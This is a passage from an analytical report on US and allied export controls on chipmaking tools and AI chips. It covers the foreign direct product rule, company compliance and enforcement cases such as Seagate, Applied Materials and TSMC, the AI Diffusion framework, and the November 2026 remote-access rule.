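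BIS can also threaten to withdraw the exemption. Toolmakers in a country that lost it would be in the same position as South Korea's, which need American permission for sales that a Japanese competitor can make with a Japanese license. Because the exemption depends on where a tool is shipped from, it also discourages Japanese and Dutch toolmakers from moving production to countries such as Malaysia.

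The exemption is a weak way to get allies to match the whole American list, though. BIS based it on what governments have the authority to do, so Japan and the Netherlands could keep it with much narrower controls than the United States had. A government without the exemption has a stronger incentive, because equivalent controls would free its companies from most of the American requirements. The threat of losing the exemption also becomes less convincing if BIS never removes anyone. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, written in 2026, finds that Washington had made no substantive update to its tool controls since December 2024.

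### What China kept buying

The delay between announcement and enforcement in 2023 gave Chinese fabs several months to stock up. A *Financial Times* analysis of Chinese customs data, cited by Allen and Goldston, found that imports of chipmaking tools in June and July rose from $2.9 billion in 2022 to $5 billion in 2023. Most came from the Netherlands and Japan.

Toolmakers' sales to China stayed high after the controls took effect. The House committee collected figures from the five largest: ASML, Tokyo Electron, and the American companies Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research. Their combined sales to China reached $38 billion in 2024, 66% more than in 2022.

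| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese tool imports, June and July | $2.9 billion (2022) | $5 billion (2023) |
| Five toolmakers' sales to China | About $23 billion (2022) | $38 billion (2024) |
| China's share of the five toolmakers' revenue | About 25% (2022) | 39% (2024) |
| China's share of Tokyo Electron's sales | 50% (April–June 2024) | 27% (January–March 2026) |
| China's share of ASML's system sales | 36% (late 2025) | 19% (January–March 2026) |

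Three of the five companies behind the $38 billion are American, so the figure does not measure the gap in allied controls, though it is often read that way. TrendForce (2025) lists China's share of each company's 2024 sales: 44% for Tokyo Electron, 42% for Lam, 41% for KLA, and 36% each for ASML and Applied Materials. If allied companies had just taken over business that American companies had to give up, the American shares should have been much lower. American rules also let toolmakers sell a great deal to China, because most Chinese companies can buy equipment for older chips and tools that work for both older and advanced chips. The committee did not accuse any of the five companies of breaking the law.

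The difference between American and allied controls is clearer when we look at who the customers were. The committee found that ASML and Tokyo Electron earned substantially more from Chinese companies on American restricted lists as Washington tightened the rules for American toolmakers. Some of those lists concern investment or military ties and do not restrict exports. This looks like backfilling, although sales to these companies fell slightly in early 2025. The committee also found that ASML sold most of its immersion DUV systems to China in 2024. The Dutch controls had cut off its best models, and Chinese fabs bought large numbers of the next best.

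Sales have fallen since. The five largest Japanese toolmakers, including Tokyo Electron and Screen, sold China 1.47 trillion yen ($9.19 billion) of equipment in the financial year that ended in March 2026. According to Global Times' *Japanese chip equipment sales to China fall 10%, as curbs ‘backfire’*, this was their first combined decline, which the newspaper puts at 10% in one place and 12% in another. Global Times belongs to the Chinese state and has a reason to present the controls as a failure, but it took the figures from Nikkei Asia, a Japanese publication. Nikkei Asia attributed the decline to Beijing's support for Chinese toolmakers. ASML's fall to 19% covers only one quarter, so it is too early to call it a trend.

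A fall in sales is weak evidence that allied governments have become stricter, because Chinese fabs had bought far more than usual for two or three years and Chinese toolmakers were improving. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC had stockpiled enough ASML scanners for three years of expansion.

### Machines already in China

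Unlike the United States, the Netherlands and Japan still let their companies service tools in advanced Chinese fabs, even machines that the companies could no longer sell there, ChinaTalk reports. A sales ban doesn't cover tools that a fab already owns, but those tools need constant upkeep. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep engineers at customers' fabs to calibrate machines, carry out preventive maintenance and replace worn parts, such as the excimer laser that produces a DUV scanner's light.

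Servicing is also profitable. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, warned that a full ban could reduce the company's revenue by 14% to 15% and its operating income by 16% to 17%, according to IO+. An allied government that matched the American rule would therefore cost its own company substantial income.

Sources disagree on how much a ban would hurt China. IO+ reports that without ASML's maintenance, fabs' yields (the share of chips that work) would decline within 12 to 18 months. Some experts quoted by ChinaTalk expect the machines to stop working within a year, but ChinaTalk itself doubts that the fabs would stop production. Most of the engineers who maintain the machines are locally hired Chinese, and Chinese fabs could employ them directly if ASML and Tokyo Electron left.

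Parts would be harder to replace than people, though unauthorized dealers already sell many components and a Chinese company, RSLaser, might eventually supply light sources. It is also unclear whether a servicing ban would cover independent suppliers such as Gigaphoton, a Japanese maker of excimer lasers. A ban would probably do the most damage to lithography, where Chinese substitutes are weakest. Chinese companies are working on replacement parts anyway, so a ban is likely to achieve less the longer the allies wait.

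### The case for deciding sale by sale

The Dutch government says its policy is "country-neutral". Schreinemacher said in 2023 that officials consider the product, its use, the buyer and the destination when deciding on a license. Japan, unlike BIS, also chose not to adopt a presumption of denial for sales to China, Reuters reported in July 2023.

Case-by-case licensing can still be strict. ASML expected no licenses for its best immersion machines in 2024, so the Dutch policy worked much like a ban on those models. The government said it was not imposing a ban on the older 1970i and 1980i. Klever argued that a targeted policy would minimize disruption to trade, which is reasonable for machines that can make ordinary car chips as well as chips for Huawei.

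The Dutch also object to being forced. In June 2026 their trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, went to Washington to lobby against the MATCH Act, the bill that would set allies a deadline. He said he wanted to keep sensitive technology out of the wrong hands, but only "on a voluntary basis", according to The Straits Times' *Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs targeting ASML sales*. His government also has a large commercial interest, since ASML is Europe's most valuable company and earned about a third of its revenue in China in 2025.

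The commercial argument is weaker than it first appears. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, said that if China were excluded, chipmakers would build the same fabs elsewhere after perhaps "a temporary hiccup". The House committee quotes this to show that toolmakers do not need the Chinese market. That conclusion is probably too confident, because Wennink was talking about demand up to 2030, and a company can lose a lot of money during a temporary disruption.

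Dutch officials also fear that wider controls would push China to build its own tools faster. Chinese toolmakers increased their share of their home market from 6% in 2020 to 14% in 2023, a period that includes the first controls. The House committee replies that China had already set this goal in 2015, when a government plan called for Chinese-made immersion scanners by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030. Controls probably still help Chinese toolmakers win orders, because a Chinese fab has less reason to try an unproven local machine when it can buy from Tokyo Electron. Even so, by late 2025 no Chinese company had a commercially viable immersion scanner.

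Allies can also point out that Washington has made its own exceptions. BIS put SMIC on the Entity List in 2020 but kept granting licenses to sell it chipmaking tools, which a Dutch official could fairly call case-by-case licensing.

The main weakness of the allied approach is that it depends on knowing who controls the buyer. The House committee describes a company owned by the city of Shenzhen that controls three chipmakers, SwaySure, PST and PXW, as well as SiCarrier, a toolmaker that hopes to replace ASML. The United States did not restrict SwaySure and PST until December 2024, and until then each could have looked like an acceptable customer. A licensing officer in The Hague or Tokyo would have had to know about the common owner and the group's links to Huawei to see a reason to refuse.

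## Why do chipmakers and toolmakers obey, and when do they adapt?

A licensing officer can refuse a sale only if the seller applies for a license. The seller can also turn the customer away, or ship the goods without a license and hope to avoid detection. For a foundry in Taiwan or a sensor plant in Germany, the American rule may be the only law against the sale, yet many such companies have obeyed it.

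### What a violation costs

A company that cares only about money obeys an export control when

P < d × (F + L)

- P is the profit from the forbidden sale, minus what the company could earn by selling the same goods or factory time to someone else.
- d is the chance that American officials discover the sale and punish it.
- F is the fine, which can be up to twice the value of the sale.
- L is the profit the company would lose without American machines, parts, software and service, reduced by any doubt that Washington would really cut them off.

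A hypothetical foundry has a Chinese customer on the Entity List (all the numbers are invented). The customer's orders would earn the foundry $2 billion more than it could make elsewhere. The foundry puts its chance of punishment at 10%. The maximum fine is $10 billion, so the expected fine is $1 billion, which is too small to deter it. But all its production lines depend on American deposition and etching machines, and losing parts and service for them would cost it another $30 billion. That raises the expected cost of selling to 10% of $40 billion, or $4 billion, so the foundry turns the customer away.

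| American inputs | F | L | Expected cost | Decision if P is $2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every production line needs them | $10 billion | $30 billion | $4 billion | Obey |
| Half the lines need them | $10 billion | $15 billion | $2.5 billion | Obey |
| A few lines need them | $10 billion | $6 billion | $1.6 billion | Sell |
| No line needs them, and the US cannot collect a fine | 0 | 0 | 0 | Sell |

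With these numbers, the foundry starts selling once L falls below $10 billion. A matching law at home would add a second penalty, but a foundry that depends heavily on American tools obeys even without that law. The law matters more as that dependence falls, because it may then be the only thing that stops the sale.

The likelihood that a violator is caught, d, is hard to know. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) reported that prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations under the Trump administration, over the alleged smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of chips. Nobody knows how many smugglers were never caught, so we can't calculate d from these figures.

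L depends on how believable the threat is. Washington might hesitate to cut TSMC off from American tools, because NVIDIA would lose its main chipmaker. If the imaginary foundry saw only a one-in-three chance of a cutoff, L would fall from $30 billion to $10 billion, and the foundry would have no financial reason to prefer obeying. The threat of a complete cutoff may therefore be weakest against the companies whose compliance the United States needs most.

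### Huawei's suppliers

TSMC stopped taking new orders from Huawei on May 15, 2020, the day Washington announced the Huawei rule (Frumusanu, 2020, *TSMC Confirms Halt to Huawei Shipments In September*). It finished existing orders and made its last shipments in mid-September. Huawei had been its second-largest customer (Caixin Global, 2020). TSMC followed the American ban for almost five years before Taiwan put Huawei on its own entity list in June 2025.

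The inequality predicts this, but TSMC's decision was also fairly easy. Its revenue in the second quarter of 2020 was 28.9% higher than a year earlier, thanks to demand from 5G networks. Because other customers wanted chips, TSMC stood to lose much less than the full profit on Huawei's orders. The case is weak evidence of what a foundry with idle factories would do.

Obeying Washington can also create a legal risk in China. TSMC told investors in its 2020 annual report that a Chinese law of January 2021 lets Chinese companies seek damages when a multinational's compliance with foreign laws harms them. Any damages would raise the cost of obeying. In 1982 European governments raised that cost enough that their companies defied Washington over the Soviet pipeline.

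Unlike TSMC, the American hard drive maker Seagate announced in September 2020 that it would keep selling to Huawei, although Seagate's only two competitors had stopped. BIS (2023) found that over the next year Seagate supplied about 7.4 million foreign-made drives, worth $1.1 billion, in 429 violations of the foreign direct product rule. Seagate also extended more than $1 billion in credit to Huawei and signed an agreement that gave it priority over Huawei's other suppliers. In April 2023 Seagate admitted the conduct and agreed to pay $300 million.

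Seagate sold its drives openly and apparently believed that the rule did not cover them. For a company that sells openly, d is mostly the chance that BIS will disagree with its lawyers. BIS said the $300 million fine was more than twice Seagate's estimated profit on the sales, which puts that profit below $150 million. Had Seagate expected a fine that large, a 50% chance of losing the legal argument would have made the sales a bad bet.

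One of the two competitors that stopped was Toshiba, so an American company was backfilling for a Japanese one. The usual worry about unilateral controls is that foreign companies will backfill for American ones.

### Mistakes and clever theories

Bosch, the German engineering group, seems to have broken the rule without understanding it. Morales (2026), in *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in ‘illicit’ sales*, puts the sales to Huawei between 2020 and 2024. The products were sensors and automotive software that two German subsidiaries had made with equipment based on American technology. BIS found that Bosch's small American export control team lacked the expertise to deal with the 2020 rule, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). Bosch reported itself, and the Justice Department declined to prosecute.

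Germany had no end-user list that covered Huawei, but Bosch reported its violations to Washington and paid a penalty. This is good evidence that the rule has force over a European company with a large American business. The case also suggests that a company with strong reasons to comply can still fail to do so for four years because the rule is hard to understand.

The American toolmaker Applied Materials tried to get around a license requirement by moving some of its production. Between 2016 and September 2020 it had lawfully sold SMIC about $1.4 billion of equipment, according to Mondaq's *Applied Materials Enforcement Action*. BIS then told it that sales to SMIC needed a license. The company began building machines in Massachusetts and finishing them in South Korea, on the theory that the Korean work made them foreign products. BIS disagreed, because nearly all the parts came from the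 United States and Applied Materials had adopted the process only to supply SMIC.

Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update* counts 56 violations by the company between November 2020 and July 2022, involving about $126 million of equipment. Internal messages showed that its staff worried SMIC would turn to competitors. In February 2026 BIS fined it $252 million, the legal maximum. Even if half of the sales revenue had been profit, the fine would have been four times that profit.

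| Company | Forbidden sales | Penalty | Penalty as share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate (2023) | $1.1 billion to Huawei | $300 million | 27% |
| Applied Materials (2026) | $126 million to SMIC | $252 million | 200% |
| Bosch (2026) | $72 million to Huawei | $36 million | 50% |

These companies misread the law or hoped that their own reading would prevail. Cadence, an American supplier of chip design software, was more culpable. It pleaded guilty in July 2025 after selling to a Chinese military university that was using another name. Cadence's lawyers had recognized the warning signs and worked to drop the customer, but the company then exported to an associated organization. It paid $140 million in penalties and forfeitures.

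BIS gave Seagate and Applied Materials suspended denial orders, which would take away their export privileges if they took effect. Applied Materials can avoid this by paying its fine and completing audits over three years. A suspended order threatens a company with the loss of its export privileges without disrupting its customers, and it is probably more believable than a threat to cut off a major supplier at once.

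Companies can't expect much help from the courts either. Teter considers several legal challenges to the rule, including a claim that BIS has exceeded the authority Congress gave it, and thinks most would fail. The chance of detection is probably rising as well. BIS received an extra $44 million for enforcement in the 2026 fiscal year and has asked for a further $215 million for 2027, enough to more than double its enforcement team.

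### Three million dies

TSMC's halt in 2020 did not keep its chips out of Huawei's products. In 2024 the Canadian company TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B AI processor and found a die (a single piece of patterned silicon) made by TSMC. The die matched a design that TSMC had manufactured for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. According to a Reuters report in Claims Journal (2025), Lennart Heim, then at the RAND Corporation, estimated that TSMC had made almost three million matching dies and that most had probably gone to Huawei. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei.

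TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and told the American and Taiwanese authorities that a restricted company might have obtained its chips. In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping AI-capable chips of seven nanometers or better to China. Two months later BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List.

Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC might face a penalty of $1 billion or more. The maximum penalty is twice the value of the sale, so that figure implies at least $500 million of chips, or about $170 per die. But by early December 2026 the US government had announced no penalty. TSMC had cooperated with the investigation and promised to invest another $100 billion in the United States, so American officials had reasons to be lenient. If they never fine TSMC, other foundries may conclude that an important company will face little penalty for a careless mistake.

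Accounts differ on how careless TSMC was. Heim said it should not have made this chip for any company based in China, because the chip was designed for AI and might end up with Huawei. TSMC says its place in the supply chain limits what it can learn about the final use of its chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security partly agreed, finding that customers could misstate a chip's performance and that contracts could forbid a foundry from examining the design files. The Bureau's existing warning sign covered chips with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, but smaller chips could also exceed the American performance limits. A customer could also order a die just below the transistor threshold and have another company package it into a faster chip.

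This is why the January 2025 rule made foundries presume that certain advanced logic chips are AI chips. A foundry can check the manufacturing process and transistor count without trusting the customer. In November 2026 BIS made the presumption harder to overcome, and TSMC reportedly paused several shipments to both Chinese and non-Chinese designers while it reviewed them. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) traces this report to Nikkei Asia and notes that TSMC has not confirmed it. If the report is true, TSMC held back some legal orders too. The precaution is sensible for a company that could lose its American tools, but the delay could put a small designer waiting for its first chips out of business.

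### One-year permits for Samsung and SK Hynix

Samsung and SK Hynix own large memory plants in China that need a steady supply of American tools and parts. After the October 2022 rules, the US government gave both companies one-year waivers. In 2023 it made them "validated end users", a longer-lasting authorization that let suppliers ship most American equipment to approved plants without individual licenses.

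BIS's *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025) announced the end of this arrangement on August 29, 2025. BIS said no American-owned fab had the same privilege. It intended to license what the plants needed to keep running, but not to let them add capacity or upgrade their technology. BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) removed the authorizations from December 31 and estimated that the change would produce 1,000 extra license applications a year. (It allowed about half an hour for each, which covers filling in the form but not waiting for the answer.)

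At the end of December, Washington reportedly approved American equipment for Samsung's and SK Hynix's Chinese plants for 2026 only, and the companies would have to reapply each year, according to SiliconANGLE's *Samsung, SK Hynix receive US approval to ship American chipmaking gear* (2025). TSMC also received an annual license for its Nanjing plant, according to a company statement that SoylentNews reposted.

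The one-year license makes the threat of a cutoff more believable. Under the old authorization, Washington had to act to stop supplies. Officials can now put pressure on a company just by delaying renewal, because supplies stop when the license expires.

In November 2026, SK Hynix was seeking a US license to equip a cleanroom it had built at its Dalian plant in 2023. It wanted to install American tools for making NAND flash, the memory that stores data in phones and computers. The company argued that using an existing room would not count as expansion. TechSpot's *US export restrictions on China threaten SK Hynix's plans* (2026), drawing on Reuters, reports that SK Hynix's subsidiary Solidigm had met with Commerce officials almost ten times since late August. The officials had neither granted the license nor formally refused it, and a license to maintain the plant in 2027 was still under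 negotiation.

Solidigm also planned to spend about $45 billion on two fabs in New York, and people familiar with the plan said it needed more production in Dalian to help pay for them. Washington wants the New York fabs, so SK Hynix has some leverage too. Lee (2026) argues in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* that the United States is imposing heavy costs on companies whose investment it needs. China's Global Times urged South Korean chipmakers to resist. SK Hynix has kept negotiating instead, and the cleanroom was still empty in November.

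### Stockpiling and backfilling

A company can obey a control while preparing for when it no longer has to. The quickest way to prepare is to buy early. Huawei had about four months in 2020 to stockpile chips from TSMC's remaining shipments, and Chinese fabs rushed to import tools before the Dutch and Japanese controls took effect in 2023.

*Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (Wang, 2026) reports that both South Korean companies are increasing equipment spending at their Chinese plants through 2027, even as access to Western tools becomes less predictable. Memory was in short supply in 2026, which gave them ordinary commercial reasons to upgrade their production lines, so not all of this spending should be called stockpiling.

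Stockpiling lowers L for a while. A fab with two years of spare parts can survive a cutoff that would soon close a fab with none. But it will eventually need more parts, and the old machines it has stockpiled can't make the next generation of chips. Grace periods, which give firms time to stockpile, therefore weaken a control mainly in its first few years.

Backfilling can last longer, because the companies doing it often break no law that applies to them. The best evidence of it in chipmaking tools is the rise in ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales to restricted Chinese companies. The House committee that reported this rise did not run a controlled comparison, so some of those sales might have happened anyway. Applied Materials' messages show only that its staff expected SMIC to switch suppliers.

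Huawei's hard drive supply suggests that extending the rule to more foreign goods can prevent backfilling. All three hard drive manufacturers depended on American technology, and two of them immediately stopped selling to Huawei. Extending the rule works less well if a capable supplier can do without American inputs or believes the rule doesn't apply to it.

### Could companies go "US-free"?

The satellite industry offers a precedent for designing out controlled parts. In 1999 Congress moved commercial satellites onto the American arms list, which put them under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). A European satellite with any part covered by ITAR, however cheap, then needed American permission to launch on a Chinese rocket, and Washington did not give it. The French manufacturer that later became Thales Alenia Space began selling "ITAR-free" satellites without those parts,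 and Chinese rockets launched several of them from 2005.

American manufacturers lost much of the world satellite market in the same years, and people in the industry often blame ITAR. Analysts dispute how much of the decline ITAR caused. The telecommunications crash after 2000 also reduced demand, and European governments were supporting their own manufacturers.

The "ITAR-free" satellites turned out to contain some ITAR-controlled parts. In 2013 the American component maker Aeroflex agreed to pay $8 million to settle State Department charges that included misclassifying electronics for satellites. Thales Alenia Space said its suppliers had wrongly told it that their parts were outside ITAR, and it stopped offering ITAR-free satellites. The next year Washington moved most commercial satellites back to the EAR but kept a zero de minimis threshold for those going to China.

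The satellite case shows that a foreign company may redesign a product to avoid a single-part rule, even for a small number of customers. The incentive is much larger in chipmaking because China buys so many tools, but designing out controlled items is also much harder. A satellite maker could replace the controlled parts with European ones, while a foundry would have to replace essential machines across its fabs and then adjust its production process until enough chips worked again.

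Washington can also change the rule after a company has paid for the redesign. Teardowns of Huawei's Mate 30 phone in late 2019 found no American chips, so the company had largely solved the problem of American content. In May 2020 Washington extended its controls to the American tools that foundries used to make Huawei's chips, and much of that work lost its value. A foreign toolmaker that spent five years removing American chips from its machines would run the risk that BIS would find another American connection to regulate.

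The law firm Skadden (2020) thought the Huawei rule might lead foreign chipmakers to look for alternatives to American tools over time. More than four years later, BIS still found American tools so widespread that it told companies to presume any chip had passed through one. The shift may still happen, but there is little sign of it at leading-edge foundries outside China.

The calculation is different inside China, because a listed fab has already lost much of its legal access to American tools and Beijing wants it to buy Chinese ones. The Chinese government has told chipmakers to use domestic tools for half of any new capacity, according to a Tom's Hardware article reposted by SoylentNews. Each foreign machine that Chinese toolmakers replace lowers L for a Chinese fab and takes a potential sale from an American or allied company.

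Huawei's use of TSMC dies suggests that this substitution was still far from complete in 2024. If SMIC could have made enough good dies, Huawei would have had much less reason to get them from TSMC through another company. This is only one case, though, and Chinese chipmakers have had two more years to improve since then.

### Measured losses and predicted ones

*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and colleagues, 2024), written for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, estimated how export controls affected American suppliers. It used supply-chain data to identify American companies that had been supplying the Chinese companies Washington targeted, then compared how they fared after the controls with how other American companies did.

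The affected suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5% more than market movements would predict, an average loss of $857 million per company and about $130 billion in total. Their profitability, employment and bank borrowing also declined. They became more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers, including some not subject to export controls, and the economists found no evidence that the suppliers replaced these customers with new partners in the United States or friendly countries.

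The loss of unlisted customers fits the reports about TSMC in November 2026. Companies seem to avoid sales that may be legal when they can't tell exactly what the rules prohibit. This caution makes a control more effective in the short run, but it also raises the cost to suppliers and gives Chinese customers another reason to find other sources.

The $130 billion figure is based on share prices, which reflect what investors expect companies to earn, so it is closer to a forecast than to lost income. The declines in profitability and employment are better evidence of harm. The estimate also covers many industries besides chips, and it does not show how much of the lost business went to foreign competitors. For toolmakers, the evidence about competitors comes mainly from sales figures, which don't separate the effect of American controls from that of China's rush to build fabs.

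Companies' forecasts deserve more suspicion because companies usually publish them while lobbying or negotiating. SK Hynix has an obvious reason to say that its New York fabs depend on Dalian. ASML's warning about the cost of a servicing ban is a prediction, whereas NVIDIA took an actual charge after Washington restricted the H20.

A forecast can also be right about one product but misleading about the whole business. In 2024, ASML may well have lost the Chinese orders it expected to lose for its best immersion machines, but Chinese fabs bought so many of its other machines that China still accounted for more than a third of its sales.

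## What happened when Washington wrote worldwide rules for AI chips?

TSMC and ASML had to follow American rules about sales to Chinese customers. In January 2025, the Biden administration went much further and claimed authority over how many AI chips almost every country could buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), also called the AI Diffusion Framework, extended the license requirement for advanced AI chips to the whole world, with exceptions that depended on where buyers were and what they would promise.

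### Rationing chips by country

BIS sorted countries into three groups:

| Group | Members | Access to AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Close partners | 18 countries, including Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan | No cap, if the buyer signed a certification |
| Middle group | Most of the world, including Poland, Switzerland, Israel, Singapore and Brazil | About 50,000 H100s per country through 2027 |
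| Embargoed countries | China, Russia and others under a US arms embargo, plus Macau | Refusal in nearly all cases |

BIS set the limits in total processing performance (TPP), a measure on which NVIDIA's H100 scores about 15,800. A single buyer in the middle group could also import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a license.

A government in the middle group could double its country's cap by signing an agreement to bring its export controls and technology security closer to American policy. A company could get more chips by meeting American security standards for its data centers. A company headquartered in a middle-group country could then buy the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s over two years.

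Even the favored buyers had to certify that, without American permission, they would not resell the chips outside the group or rent them to outsiders for training the most advanced models. A Dutch or Japanese cloud company would therefore have enforced American rationing on its own customers.

The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls new license exceptions aim to protect AI* describes the rules' purpose as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying countries and companies that accept security conditions. BIS also had reason to worry about data centers abroad. In ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls*, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data center capacity in a few years, much of it serving ByteDance and other Chinese companies. Meta had roughly that much capacity worldwide at the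 start of 2024.

Washington had leverage for such a bargain. The FDPR covers the best AI chips wherever they are made, so a country that refused the terms had no comparable supplier. But foreign governments had little part in writing the terms. BIS issued the framework as an interim final rule, so other governments and companies could formally comment only on a finished text. Comments were due on May 15, 2025, the day most of the obligations were to begin.

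The European Commission objected publicly as soon as BIS released the framework. Only 10 of the EU's 27 members were in the favored group, so Polish companies faced a cap on chip purchases that French companies did not, although both countries belong to the EU's single market. The Commission argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. NVIDIA said the framework would weaken American competitiveness without improving security.

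On May 13, two days before most of the obligations would have begun, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the framework. It said the country groups would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Morrison Foerster notes that the decision came amid protests from industry and allies. The protests may not have been decisive, because the new Trump administration was dropping much of its predecessor's AI policy.

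The framework did not last long enough to show whether rationing chips could get other governments to cooperate. A government that started work on an agreement in January would have learned in May that an agreement would no longer bring a larger cap. Congress had made a similar promise to cooperating countries in 1988, and it too went unfulfilled for years.

### Eighteen months without a replacement

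The Commerce Department promised a new system but did not publish one until November 2026. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) compares this to throwing out a working toaster before buying another. In the meantime, Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best American AI chips, but they could apparently rent them in third countries. BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside the EAR, because the provider ships nothing to the customer.

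Renting became an important source of computing power for China. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that it supplied about a fifth of China's AI computing power in November 2026, and about a third of the computing power that can train the most advanced models, equivalent to roughly 1.2 million H100s. These estimates come from a model and could be well off. ChinaTalk had put the overall share at more than a third in April.

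### H200 sales to China

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that NVIDIA could sell its H200 chip to China. The H200 has about the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H100, far above the American limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the change into effect on January 15. Every sale still requires a license, but the bureau now reviews applications for chips up to about the H200's level case by case instead of presuming denial.

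Besides laboratory testing and the cap of half its American sales volume, the exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American order and that production for China will not take foundry capacity from chips for American users. The Chinese buyer must screen its customers to prevent unauthorized remote access. The exporter must also give BIS a list of remote users who are located in, or have parent companies in, any of eight countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

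Some of these conditions protect security, while others give American customers priority. A foreign government could reasonably see the conditions as partly trade policy, especially since Washington also takes 25% of the revenue.

With the new policy, Washington gave up some consistency and, at least in the first months, gained very little business. Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Close Beijing Summit* (2026) reports that by mid-May no H200 had reached any of ten approved Chinese buyers. In September the research firm TrendForce projected that foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market would fall from 34% in 2025 to 21% in 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026).

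The January change was awkwardly timed for Europe, which had begun requiring licenses for powerful AI chips only two months earlier. But Europe did not have to undo anything, because its entry requires a license without specifying how officials should decide. It therefore works equally well whether American policy is strict or lenient.

### The Affiliates Rule

On September 30, 2025, BIS published the Affiliates Rule, which extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones. This closed a gap that had let listed companies buy through subsidiaries. It also meant that foreign sellers would have to do a lot of work to find out who owned each customer.

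On October 9, China announced wider export controls on rare earths, the metals used in magnets, motors and many weapons. Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea three weeks later, and each side agreed to suspend its new measure for a year. In *Outcomes of Trump-Xi meeting; No deal yet for Nvidia chips; Gaokao*, Bishop (2025) thought this was the first time Washington had conceded on export controls in a trade negotiation with China.

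The Bureau of Industry and Security suspended the Affiliates Rule about six weeks after it took effect. It has since extended the suspension to January 10, 2027, without considering the public comments on the original rule. Tariff relief and China's pause on its rare earth controls expire on the same date, according to The Business Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

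In September 2026 the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said national security export controls had been "off the table" in that week's talks with China. The Affiliates Rule is hard to reconcile with a general policy of keeping such controls out of trade talks. Either the rule was not important to national security, and foreign companies had little reason to spend money complying with it, or it was important and Washington had traded it away.

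### The rule of November 19, 2026

Ten days after extending that suspension, BIS put a new worldwide rule into effect. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. That is an odd thing for an agency to say about its own rule, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets it as a sign that the government was divided.

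Under the first part, a supplier needs a license to send advanced AI chips to a data center anywhere outside the United States if the supplier knows that the center gives companies headquartered in China, Macau or another embargoed country access to more than 12 million units of aggregate TPP (about 760 H100s).

Suppose a Malaysian cloud company rents 500 H100s to a Chinese carmaker at one site and 400 to a Chinese game studio at another.

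1. The two customers have access to about 7.9 million and 6.3 million units, so neither site reaches the threshold by itself.

2. If the company runs the sites as a single pool, BIS treats them as "linked data centers" and adds the two figures together. The total is 14.2 million, so anyone who knowingly supplies more advanced chips to either site needs a license.

3. The supplier has to ask who the data center's customers are and who owns them. If the data center can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a violation.

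4. Using a local customer as a go-between does not help. Holland & Knight explains that the computing power still counts if a non-Chinese customer uses it to train models for a Chinese company.

5. The Malaysian company may need a license itself, even if it buys no more chips. BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a transfer within the country. Data centers that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until about February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions".

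The rule exempts computing power that only runs recommendation systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop, but it does not exempt American companies that operate data centers abroad. BIS says it will consider applications case by case, but it has not said what will count in an applicant's favor.

The second part requires a license to ship advanced AI chips to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Here BIS did exempt buyers with an American headquarters or parent, as long as the supplier reports each month. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) counts about 45 countries where exports now need such licenses, up from about 40.

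BIS will consider each country's export controls and how far its authorities cooperate with Washington, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *EUA restringem exportação de chips de IA para o Brasil* (2026). This keeps part of the January 2025 bargain, but without a published cap or a stated reward. The United Arab Emirates has better terms under changes made in July 2026. BIS presumes that it will approve most chip exports there, and some preapproved buyers need no license.

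The third part is about governments that tolerate evasion. Besides import restrictions and new license requirements, the Bureau of Industry and Security threatens to downgrade a country's status in the American export control system. The Commerce Secretary can also add countries to the list of five after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

BIS formally removed most of the 2025 framework, including the caps and the favored group's exemption. It kept the worldwide scope of the advanced-computing FDPR, so it can restrict another country by changing only its own license requirements.

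WilmerHale points out that the new threshold is less than half of the 26.9 million units that a buyer could import without a license under the 2025 framework. But the old threshold limited how many chips an ordinary buyer could get, while the new one limits how much computing power a data center can provide to Chinese companies, so the new rule is much looser for a data center in Poland with no Chinese customers.

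### A new reading of an old rule

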